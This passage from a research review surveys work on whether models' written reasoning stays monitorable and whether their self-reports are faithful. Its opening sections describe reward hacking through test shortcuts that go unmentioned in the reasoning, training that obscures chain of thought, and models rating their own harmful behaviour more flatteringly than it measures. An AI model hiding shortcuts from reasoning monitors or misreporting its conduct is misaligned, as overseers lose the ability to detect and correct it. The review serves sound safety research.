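The Price equation is true by definition when every term is measured exactly, so its agreement with the data is unsurprising. The more useful result is that a correlation measured at the start gave some indication of later changes, which could warn developers early. If silent shortcuts earn more reward than mentioned ones in the first few hundred responses, the silent share is likely to rise. But to check this, developers need to recognise silent shortcuts without relying on the reasoning, for example from features of the solution, as Google did.

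### Leaving the reasoning unscored

The simplest safeguard is to keep the reasoning out of the reward. Dragan and Popa cite the accidental penalty as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. After its own accidents, OpenAI also kept its policy of avoiding grading its models' reasoning, and it is working on internal processes to prevent more accidents. Developers can still use another model to check the reasoning for cheating, as long as the result does not affect the reward.

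The drawback is that developers may read an open admission of cheating and still have to reward the response. In the invented example, this leaves shortcuts in 77 per cent of responses. To reduce that figure, developers have to repair the tests so that shortcuts no longer work, which removes the reward for them whether or not the reasoning mentions them. Repairing tests takes more effort than applying a penalty, and someone has to find each flaw, but reasoning that mentions shortcuts makes the flaws easier to find.

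A strict version of the rule would also exclude rewards that might improve reasoning. Nie and colleagues rewarded sentences that a passage supported, and Yu and colleagues rewarded reasoning that affected the answer. Under the Google DeepMind framework, such rewards may be aligned with the task and do no harm. Developers would also have to give up penalties for long reasoning, and so pay for more computing time. They could make exceptions for rewards that they judge to be aligned or orthogonal, but a mistake would be hard to notice because it would damage the reasoning that would have revealed it.

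*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to act on detected shortcuts without a penalty. The method, GRAFT, adds a separate set of weights to the model. When a monitor detects a shortcut, what the model learns from it goes only into these weights, which the developers remove after training. In the experiments, removing them could also prevent shortcuts that the monitor was unable to detect, and the models still learned the intended task. Silent shortcuts therefore did not necessarily regain their advantage, even though a shortcut that the monitor misses can still affect the rest of the model. Hu and colleagues have tried the method only with small models and simple monitors.

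Leaving the reasoning unscored may not be enough to keep it informative. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, found that scoring only the outputs during training can still change what the reasoning reveals.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how other parts of a model's development affect how well it solves problems without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes in that reasoning. Models that predicted text better after pre-training, and models with certain changes to their architecture, did better without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the reasoning.

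Neither ability shows that a model hides anything, and Pachocki and colleagues call both imperfect indicators. But a model that has both needs to write down less and can more easily choose what to leave out. Developers may not notice that a model has this control over its reasoning. According to Cheng, as of October 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro still had more of this control than any current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist. Pachocki and colleagues expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent, so even a developer who never scores the reasoning may find that it reveals less with each new model.

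## When models learn to explain their own choices

Besides reading a model's chain of thought, developers can ask the model directly what influenced a choice or what it would do in some situation. An accurate reply does not prove that the model knows anything about itself. If a model favours quiet flats and says quiet matters to it, it may only be repeating what most people want in a flat.

To check that a model isn't just using common sense, researchers test for privileged access, which is knowledge a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same behavioural data lacks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internals, cites a finding that casts doubt on such access. Models predicted their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted other models' temperatures.

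### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

The usual test comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*. They asked a model about a property of an answer it would give, without letting it write the answer or any reasoning. For example, if a model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", it should report that the second character of its answer would be "u". They trained models on 30,000 questions like this about their own answers, then tested them on six kinds of task that were not in the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

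The researchers also trained a different model on the same facts about the first one. If common sense or patterns in the training data were enough, the other model should predict the first model as well as the first model predicts itself.

| Model being predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

The advantage held in both directions, so it cannot come from one model being more capable. More training data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent. The self-trained Llama also predicted more accurately how often it would give each possible answer. On one task, its predicted frequencies were off by 8.7 points on average, compared with 21.3 for the other model. For the weaker GPT-3.5, however, the accuracy advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

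In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour, without telling it how its answers would change. On new questions where its answer had changed, it predicted the new answer 35.4 per cent of the time and the old one 21.7 per cent.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the model works out its answer internally and then derives the property from it. This would be a limited form of privileged access, because it reveals what the model would answer but not why. It also seems to work only for short answers. For instance, the models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write.

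Later tests gave conflicting results on how common privileged access is. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. But in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models explained themselves better than other models could explain them, even when the other models were more capable. Models were also better at explaining models more similar to themselves, so part of the advantage may come from similarity.

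*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaced a model's explanation of its answer with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations were better guides to the model's behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports privileged access in frontier models, but models that did well on one task did not always do well on another.

### Preferences that common sense cannot guess

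Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, took a different approach to common sense by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. They made up the tastes of 100 characters, each of whom chooses between two versions of one kind of thing. Macbeth, for instance, chooses between flats. The two options differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute i has a random weight pᵢ between −100 and 100. If xᵢ is an option's value for that attribute, rescaled to a common range, the character prefers the option with the higher total

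Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ

Macbeth is therefore as likely to want a low ceiling as a high one. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices for each character, without showing the models the weights. They then asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute. They did this in a separate conversation, so the model could not look back at its choices and infer the weights from them.

The reported weights correlated with the weights behind the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. To further check whether common sense could explain the reports, the researchers asked the original models the same questions. Their reports were almost unrelated to the trained models' weights, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01.

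Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters. On the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The models also became better at describing preferences they had not been trained to have, with correlations rising from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the models could have used common sense to make both the choices and the reports.

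### Correct choices before correct explanations

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with open models so they could follow the reports during training and examine the models' internals. They trained the models only to make the right choices for 100 characters, not to report weights.

For each character, they used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best predicted the model's choices between two options. They also averaged the weights the model stated in 24 separate reports. The decision score is the correlation between the estimated weights and the weights the character was meant to have. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the estimated weights and the weights the model reported. A model that had learned the wrong preferences could still get a perfect faithfulness score by describing them correctly.

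To see how the faithfulness score works, suppose a model chooses washing machines for a character with odd tastes, and two possible reports describe its choices.

| Attribute | Weight behind the choices | Accurate report | Common-sense report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 80 | −60 |
| Price | 50 | 30 | −80 |
| Capacity | −100 | −90 | 80 |
| Energy use | −30 | −40 | −40 |
| Length of warranty | 20 | 20 | 100 |
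| **Faithfulness score** | | **0.97** | **−0.56** |

The common-sense report happens to do badly for this character, but it would do well for one with ordinary tastes. Over many characters with random weights, the scores of such reports should average about zero.

Qwen3-32B learned to make good choices before it could explain them. At checkpoint 1,000, a copy of the model saved early in training, its decision score was 0.82 but its faithfulness was about 0.25. By checkpoint 3,000, its decision score had risen to 0.92 and its faithfulness to 0.83.

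The model's reports were moderately faithful before this training, presumably because common sense guided both its choices and its reports. Training on the characters' choices seems to have changed the model's choices before its reports. So training the model to choose correctly made its self-reports less accurate at first, and more of the same training made them accurate again.

This delay may not be typical. Atkinson and colleagues tried 15 combinations of training settings and selected this one partly for its faithfulness. When they let the model reason before it answered, its faithfulness stayed fairly high throughout. In a 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, either the two scores rose together or faithfulness stayed low.

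Smaller Qwen3 models also learned to choose well, with decision scores of about 0.9, but their reports did not recover. The versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with clearly negative faithfulness scores, so their reports tended to reverse the weights behind their choices. Reports based on common sense should score about zero, so they would not explain this result. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for it.

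### Where a model stores its preferences

The researchers had trained small add-ons to each layer of the 32-billion-parameter model and left its original weights alone. To find out which layers held the characters' preferences, they removed the add-ons one layer after another and measured how the choices and reports changed. The model has 64 layers, and the effects appeared five or six layers earlier in the faithful checkpoint than in the unfaithful one. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the model can report a preference only if it is stored early enough to be used by the later layers that put things into words.

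The researchers tested this idea on the 14-billion-parameter model. Its reports stayed unfaithful when they trained all 40 layers, but became much more faithful when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only late layers left faithfulness around zero or below, so training fewer layers doesn't by itself explain the improvement. This is fairly strong evidence that location matters, because the researchers controlled where the model could store what it learned.

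They also looked for a way to recognise a faithful model without checking its reports. They trained 32 pairs of further add-ons. Both add-ons in a pair were trained on the same new character, one built on the early checkpoint and the other on the late one. They estimated how much each part of an add-on contributed to the model's choices and how much to its reports. The similarity between the two sets of estimates averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. As a causal check, they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the add-on's effect.

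This suggests that the faithful models use some of the same computation to choose and to report. But every faithful model in the comparison was built on the late checkpoint, so the longer training could have produced the similarity in some other way. Within the early checkpoint, where faithfulness varied across characters, the relationship was much weaker, with a correlation of 0.20. The scores of the two groups also overlapped, so the method cannot yet certify that an individual model is faithful.

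### Explanations that follow a changing model

Training a model to explain its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the explanations in the training data go out of date, in *Introspective Coupling*.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. If it answered A with the hint and B without it, the correct explanation was that removing the hint would change its answer to B. The researchers collected such explanations from the original model and trained it to give them. If the model answers B with or without the hint after training, the explanation it was trained to give is no longer true.

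To limit such changes, the researchers minimised

explanation loss + λ · KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

The explanation loss is lowest when the model reproduces the explanations in the training data. The KL divergence measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from their original values, and λ sets how strongly training penalises that change.

The model's behaviour still changed a little, and its explanations changed with it. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanations fit the new behaviour better in 79 per cent of cases. The figure was 82 per cent when models judged people's conduct in Reddit posts, and 63 per cent when they explained how a user's stated role affected refusals. The models had learned to describe their current behaviour better than the behaviour they were taught to describe. Guo and colleagues call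 this introspective coupling.

Without the penalty, the behaviour drifted much further and the result reversed, with the explanations fitting the original model better than the current one. Late in training on hinted questions, the model's answers matched the original model's about 86 per cent of the time with the penalty and 54 per cent without it.

Guo and colleagues then tested whether the model had to stay close to its original behaviour or only to the explanations in the training data. They rewrote the explanations at every training step so that a chosen share of them was true of the current model. When at least 70 per cent were true, the model's explanations followed its current behaviour. At 60 per cent or below, they became inaccurate for both its original and current behaviour. The model's match to its original behaviour stayed at about one half throughout, so the difference came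 from the accuracy of the training explanations.

The wrong explanations in this test were random. In Friedl and colleagues' formal model, random errors do no harm even when only 60 per cent of the labels are true, but in actual training they did some harm.

The 70 per cent threshold does not always hold. The researchers also trained Qwen on explanations of Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour, which agreed with Qwen's own only 53 per cent of the time. Qwen still described its current behaviour better than that of either original model, although its accuracy fell from 88 to 69 per cent. They had run the threshold test at a higher learning rate, which makes each training step change the model more. In another test, very high learning rates moved the behaviour far from the training explanations, yet the advantage in describing current behaviour grew. Guo and colleagues present this as evidence against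 their account.

### Ruling out easier explanations

The new behaviour might have been easier to explain. To check this, Guo and colleagues trained a copy of the original model on the changed model's behaviour and explanations. This copy explained the changed model correctly 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 88 per cent when the changed model explained itself.

They also used questions that can't be answered from common sense, such as how an invented scheme would classify an invented crystal. They trained a model on answers to these questions and, separately, on explanations of its behaviour on ordinary hinted questions. The model then correctly explained its behaviour on the invented questions 90.5 per cent of the time, although it had not been trained on explanations of that behaviour. A model that had not learned the invented answers explained this behaviour only at chance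 level.

Changing the activations gave evidence of shared computation similar to what Atkinson and colleagues found. Guo and colleagues copied activations between pairs of prompts with the same hint and measured how much each change moved the model's answer and its explanation. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.53 in the one trained without it and 0.20 in the original model.

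If the effect holds more widely, developers could train explanations alongside other behaviour without constantly collecting new explanations. When Guo and colleagues added training on warm, empathetic replies, which tends to make models more sycophantic, the models' explanations changed to match their behaviour. But each model learned to explain only one kind of influence, and its behaviour had to vary enough to provide useful examples. For example, a model that refuses nearly every harmful request can learn to say "my answer would not change" without learning anything about itself.

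### Models that rate themselves as harmful

A model's description of itself sometimes changes without any training on explanations. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it harmful in many other ways, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether such models recognise this change in themselves.

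They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then tried to reverse the damage with correct answers or secure code. None of the training data described the model. To measure harmfulness, they gave each model 320 provocative prompts and scored the worst of its ten replies to each. They also asked each model to rate itself in four ways: a direct choice, an agreement scale, a number, and an indirect method in which the language of its reply indicated its choice. The table gives averages over the three sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

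| Training | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The original models were almost harmless, with a measured harmfulness of 0.07, and they also rated their own harmfulness as low. Across all 15 versions, measured and self-rated harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79.

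The study controls for common sense by comparing each model with its own earlier and later versions. A model relying on general beliefs about AI assistants would give the same rating every time, unless the fine-tuning also changed those beliefs. But the ratings could change without self-examination. A model trained to answer trivia questions wrongly might also answer wrongly when asked whether it is harmless. This would not explain the ratings from models trained on insecure code, which had not learned to answer questions wrongly. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the training might also teach a model to describe itself as misaligned, as one more learned behaviour. Asking the models to rate AI assistants in general would help to distinguish these explanations.

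Training the models on correct trivia answers improved their self-ratings more than their behaviour. The full-sized model's harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18, but the two smaller models still averaged about 0.55, even though their self-ratings had dropped. The two measures are not strictly comparable, because one records a model's worst replies and the other how it rates itself overall. Still, a developer who relied on the smaller models' self-ratings would have thought the training had fixed them.

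### Correct behaviour without a correct description

Training can also teach a model to follow a rule in a way that prevents it from stating the rule. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar when choosing ingredients. One version learned to imitate recipes that used substitutes, while another received a higher reward the more of the five it left out. In both versions, the share of dishes with none of the five ingredients rose from 4 to about 90 per cent.

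Agarwal then asked the models which ingredients a traditional chef would use that they would avoid. On average, the original model named 0.48 of the five ingredients, the imitating version 0.16 and the rewarded version 0.07. The original model used these ingredients in nearly every dish, so its higher score does not show better self-knowledge. The trained models did have a rule against using them but almost never reported it.

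The reward penalised the names of the ingredients wherever they appeared, so the model seems to have learned to avoid the words. When asked what a professional chef would put in a dish, the original model mentioned at least one of the five ingredients for 93 per cent of dishes, the imitating version for 36 per cent and the rewarded version for 14 per cent. The model cannot report that it avoids garlic if it no longer writes the word "garlic". Adding 20 examples of correct self-description to the 900 training recipes did not help. The experiment covers only one small model and one set of ingredients, but it shows how rewarding correct behaviour can stop a model from using the words it needs to describe that behaviour accurately.

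The strongest evidence that models' self-descriptions come from common sense is in Blandfort and Pawar's *Strangers to Themselves* (2026). They asked 12 models to predict how often they would do things such as give in to a user's pushback, lie under pressure or exploit a flawed test, then compared the predictions with the measured rates across different situations. To separate self-knowledge from general knowledge, they also asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general".

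| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Question about itself, with a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Question about AI agents in general, with the same description | 0.16 |
| Question about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Question about AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |

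Asking models about themselves gave no advantage in predicting their behaviour, but it did make their answers more flattering. Given only a description, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Frontier models showed no clear sign of better self-knowledge than smaller ones. Fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing their earlier behaviour. The gains did not carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour.

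These negative results may be compatible with the successes on invented characters and hints. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that in the successful cases, the model computes the property it is asked to report when it responds to a single prompt, so training can connect that computation to a report. A washing machine's noise, for example, has to affect each choice in which it matters. But no single response requires a model to compute how often it would lie across hundreds of situations, so training may have no such computation to connect to a report. The self-ratings of harmfulness are a partial exception, though *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls such untrained awareness of learned behaviour unreliable. If Blandfort and Pawar are right, training a model to choose well could help it say what it weighed in a choice without helping it predict how often it would lie.

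## Reports of states planted inside a model

A language model's true statement about itself, such as that it is a transformer, may only repeat a sentence from its training. Developers could train a network of another design to make the same statement falsely. Statements about thoughts and feelings are no better as evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes what Jonathan Birch calls the gaming problem: human writing contains so many accounts of inner life that a model trained on it can produce all the usual signs of one, whether or not it has one. Researchers therefore need stricter tests to tell whether a model is reporting an internal state or repeating what it learned in training.

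### Four criteria for introspection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is correct.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: this influence runs inside the network and not through text the model has already written. A model that sees it has mentioned bread three times, and concludes that something is pushing it towards bread, fails this criterion.
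- Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in the state, and does not just put the state into words. Suppose researchers stimulate the concept of love, and the model begins "I am thinking about" and ends with "love". The stimulation may have produced the word directly, without the model registering anything about itself.

The sentence about being a transformer is accurate but may not be grounded.

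### Injecting a concept

Concept injection tests for grounding by planting a known state. To find a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it and would do so on some trials, and asked whether it detected one. On injection trials, he added the vector v to the activation h at one layer, with a strength α:

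h′ = h + αv

The yes-or-no question is aimed at the fourth criterion. A bread vector pushes the model towards the word "bread", but not obviously towards "yes".

With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials, meaning that it reported an injection before writing the concept's name and then named the concept correctly. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the ordinary Claude models reported one. The vectors did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general push towards agreement does not explain the result. Opus 4.1 also still detected injections in 18 per cent of trials when Lindsey invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. This makes it less likely that the model claimed detections just to get a chance to talk about the injected concept.

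The ability depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. Successful answers also contained details that nobody could verify, such as a thought feeling "overly intense".

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally called the word an accident. When he also injected a vector representing that word into the model's activations before the reply, the model tended to say it had meant to write the word. Its answer therefore depended on an earlier internal state and not only on the text. The answer was still false, because the model had not chosen the word, so a report can be grounded in an internal state without being accurate.

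### What post-training adds and hides

Models with only pre-training often claimed to detect injections that had not happened, and none that Lindsey tested had a success rate above its false-alarm rate. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found the same in the pre-trained Gemma 3 27B, which reported an injection in about 40 per cent of trials with an injection and 42 per cent of trials without one.

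To find out which stage of training makes the difference, they tested saved versions of OLMo 3.1 32B and trained others themselves. The table gives the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, so a model that cannot tell the two kinds of trial apart scores zero.

| Training after pre-training | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Developers' fine-tuning on example replies | −11.5 |
| Developers' preference training after that | +9.8 |
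| Researchers' preference training on 5,000 pairs | +14.4 |
| Researchers' fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone | −13.5 |
| Researchers' preference training with shuffled pairs | +0.6 |

The model learned to detect injections when trained to compare better replies with worse ones, but not when trained to imitate the better ones. Removing any one subject area from the pairs of replies did not eliminate this ability. The ability also appeared before the developers' reinforcement-learning stage.

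Post-training also seems to suppress true reports. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in the post-trained Gemma's activations that leads the model to refuse requests. With a fairly weak injection, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The researchers suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states, and so they also deny injections they have detected, which would be a case of learned substitution.

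### From an injection to a report

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues traced how an injection leads to a report. Their prompts contained ten labelled words. The researchers injected a concept at one of the words or at none, and the model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The text was the same every time, and only the first token of the answer counted, so the model could not find clues in anything it had written.

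On average, Qwen3-4B found the right word in 54 per cent of injection trials, Llama 3.1 8B in 44 per cent and Gemma 3 12B in 66 per cent. Guessing among the ten would give 10 per cent. The models' rates are higher than they would be for typical concepts, because the researchers kept the 300 concepts that each model located best. Llama also gave many false alarms, correctly answering "none" in only 63 per cent of trials without an injection.

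Two small groups of attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, had different effects. In the middle layers, 32 "gate heads" affected whether the model reported an injection. In a later layer, one or two "router heads" helped select the position it named. To separate these effects, the researchers copied the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word, and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' word in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the gate heads' word in 3 to 5 per cent. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run without an injection, the models mostly stopped naming positions, even though the router heads still supplied one.

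A model can therefore have information about a change and still answer "none". The size of the change alone does not determine the answer either. Concepts that the models located well produced changes in the gate heads' main input that were only 8 to 22 per cent larger, but the heads responded to them 20 to 80 per cent more strongly.

### Injected pain

In his injected-pain experiments of November 2026, Ferrara tested the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose answers never named the pain. He also tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B with its trained denial of feelings removed. For these three models, he used three wordings of the question and four injection strengths, making 36 conditions of 120 trials each. In 35 conditions, no trial produced a report of pain. In the other, Llama's answers named pain in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 of the same 120 when it was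 given only its own altered text, without the vector.

In these trials, the vector was active during the task but not while the model answered the question about its state. Ferrara therefore repeated the test with the vector active throughout. At about the strength used in the study that first described the pain direction, the models named pain in at most 1.9 per cent of reports. At a higher strength, Llama named it in 37.8 per cent of reports about itself and 38.3 per cent of its judgements of a neutral passage by someone else, so the vector had affected its judgements in general, not just its reports about itself.

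Copies of the models without the vector did better than the models themselves. Ferrara gave each copy its model's altered replies as if someone else had written them. At the higher strength, the copies recognised pain in 15 to 79 per cent of the replies, depending on the model.

In 6 of 20 comparisons, however, models named injected sadness or fear more often when describing themselves than when judging the neutral passage. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, named injected fear 37.2 per cent of the time when describing itself and 7.5 per cent when judging the passage. The study also covered only open models of up to 32 billion parameters, while Lindsey's best results came from the most capable models he tested.

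### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

At the highest strength and with one wording, Llama reported that something had changed in 8 of 120 trials where the text alone gave no clue, but it did not call the change pain. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) similarly reports that two large open models could detect that researchers had injected something but could not identify it, and then tended to guess concrete, positive words. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B, a model for images and text, reported 61 per cent of concept injections with no false alarms, but named the concept in only 3.3 per cent of trials. This rose to 8.7 per cent when researchers just asked for the first word that came to mind.

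A model that has to guess its own state may take the answer from the prompt. In the impossible data-entry task, models lowered their discomfort ratings after using a tool that supposedly reset them, and Szeider traced this effect mainly to the tool's description. With the soothing description and a neutral response from the tool, ratings fell by 1.29 points on the seven-point scale, about as much as with the full wording. Telling models to treat such language as cosmetic and rate only progress on the task did not suppress the effect in two of the four models. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites experiments in which anxious prompts raised models' scores on anxiety questionnaires and relaxing prompts partly lowered them again.

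The task was equally impossible in all of Szeider's 200 runs, so his result rules out using the ratings to judge how the task is going. However, he did not hold the models' activations fixed, so the ratings may still have followed a change in internal state.

### The dispute over privileged access

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that a causal link between a state and a report is not enough for introspection. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. His fever causes him to report a fever, but anyone could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues define introspection as a process that gives a system more reliable information about its internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less.

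Song and colleagues tested an example by Comsa and Shanahan, in which a model wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged whether its sampling temperature was high or low. The four models they tested almost always answered "high" when asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. The models also had no advantage in judging their own temperature. These results refute the example as a case of introspection, but they are weak evidence about introspection in general, because the temperature is a setting in the program that picks tokens from the network's output, and the network normally receives no direct information about it.

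Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, examined tests in which the state is inside the network. In one, researchers measured how strongly a model held to a fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt claimed that the capital was Rome. They sorted the measurements into three groups and had the model predict the group from a few examples. Llama 3 70B predicted the correct group 46 per cent of the time for the true answer and 54 per cent for the false one. A simple classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome", without access to the model's later processing, scored 50 and 55 per cent. In another test, the researchers made the labels depend on an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the meaning of the text, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the most common label.

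Concept injection avoids this problem because the text contains no clue. Singh and colleagues object that a model may detect only that something is odd. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed the usual test, often reported an injection in these trials. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell manipulated prompts from injections.

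Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an oddity is introspection, provided the oddity is internal and the report depends on it. Much of this reply seems right. A person can correctly report being anxious without knowing whether coffee or bad news caused it, and Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. The obsessive prompt also changes the model's activations, so "something is unusual" may be a faithful report even when "someone injected a thought" is false.

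The reply is weaker on the fourth criterion, metacognitive representation. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports would be accurate, grounded and internal, but the rule would not represent anything about itself. Lindsey concedes that he did not directly demonstrate a metacognitive representation. The rule would still be useful to someone who wants to know only whether the activations were altered, but it would not help answer questions about wants or feelings.

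The dispute affects what training can be blamed for. Rewarding a model for a particular description of a state it has no access to can only produce a fabricated report. But if the model has access and a trained denial blocks the answer, as Macar and colleagues suspect, training has kept it from giving a true report. The model may give the same reply in both cases, so researchers need interventions such as removing the refusal direction to tell them apart.

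### Training on questions with known answers

Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, accept that language models' current statements about their inner lives are worthless as evidence, and propose training models to make better ones. They want to find out whether AI systems have experiences or desires that would matter morally. Nobody can check a model's answers about this, so they would train it on questions about itself that people can check, such as whether it knows more about one topic than another, whether it wrote a given text, and which part of a prompt most influenced its answer.

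Correct answers to these questions are also faithful, so rewarding correctness rewards accurate self-description. But the model could still get the answers from something other than its internal states. To prevent this, Perez and Long would remove documents about the model from its training text and stop it from writing and grading many answers to work out its abilities.

Perez and Long would also limit the incentives that bias reports. Developers could filter out text about consciousness and feelings, or label it as distorting during training and then always ask questions under the opposite label. In preference training, they would discard any example in which the model describes its own feelings, so that raters reward neither claims nor denials. Perez and Long also recommend training for general truthfulness, hoping that a model with a strong habit of answering truthfully will keep doing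 so when nobody knows the answer.

To estimate what introspection adds, they would compare the model with a control trained on similar questions about the outside world. If the trained model reports having desires 60 per cent of the time and the control does so 30 per cent of the time, the odds are 1.5 and about 0.43 respectively. The ratio of these odds, 3.5, would suggest that the model's information about itself favours the answer "yes".

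The proposal assumes that a model which learns to apply concepts such as "uncertainty" to itself will also apply "pain" and "desire" correctly. Perez and Long would test this by leaving whole categories of checkable questions out of the training and then testing the model on them. They acknowledge that the model might instead give the answers human writers or raters would expect, much like an evaluation simulator. The training might also create the states it is meant to reveal, since some theories hold that representing one's own states is part of being conscious.

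### Whether the training generalises

Later experiments support the first half of the proposal. Models trained to predict their own answers, as in Binder and colleagues' work, improved on new kinds of task. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping trained models to report facts about their own computation. He used mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A typical question was which expert the router in layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". A program can record the right answer, and with up to 256 experts in a layer, a guess is rarely correct.

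The models learned to answer many such questions, including naming the experts, but could not learn what share of the weight the top expert received. The skill carried over to longer conversations and to questions about the model's own earlier answers about experts. Because training changes the routing, Geiping took the correct answer from the same computation he was training on. He argues that an out-of-date answer describes a state the model is no longer in, so the model could learn it only by guessing from the context. When the right answer had changed during training, the models mostly gave the new one.

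Geiping also points out that an outsider could verify the answers to all of Perez and Long's training questions, but not to the questions they ultimately care about. Success on the verifiable questions, including his own, doesn't test whether it carries over to the others.

Evidence is mixed on whether training a model to report some planted states helps it report others. Macar and colleagues trained a single added vector to help Gemma report injections, and it raised detection of concepts outside the training by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms. Ferrara trained Llama and Qwen to name six injected states and tested them on five others. Both named the trained states without error, but on the new ones Llama was never right, and Qwen was right in at most 6 per cent of trials under the wording used in training. Qwen called sadness "pain" every time and usually called anger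 "fear". The training never rewarded the names of the new states, so it may have taught the models to avoid those answers, and Ferrara tried only one split between trained and new states. Still, a developer who tested only the trained states would have seen a perfect score and would not have known that Qwen's "pain" could mean sadness.

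## Training a separate confession

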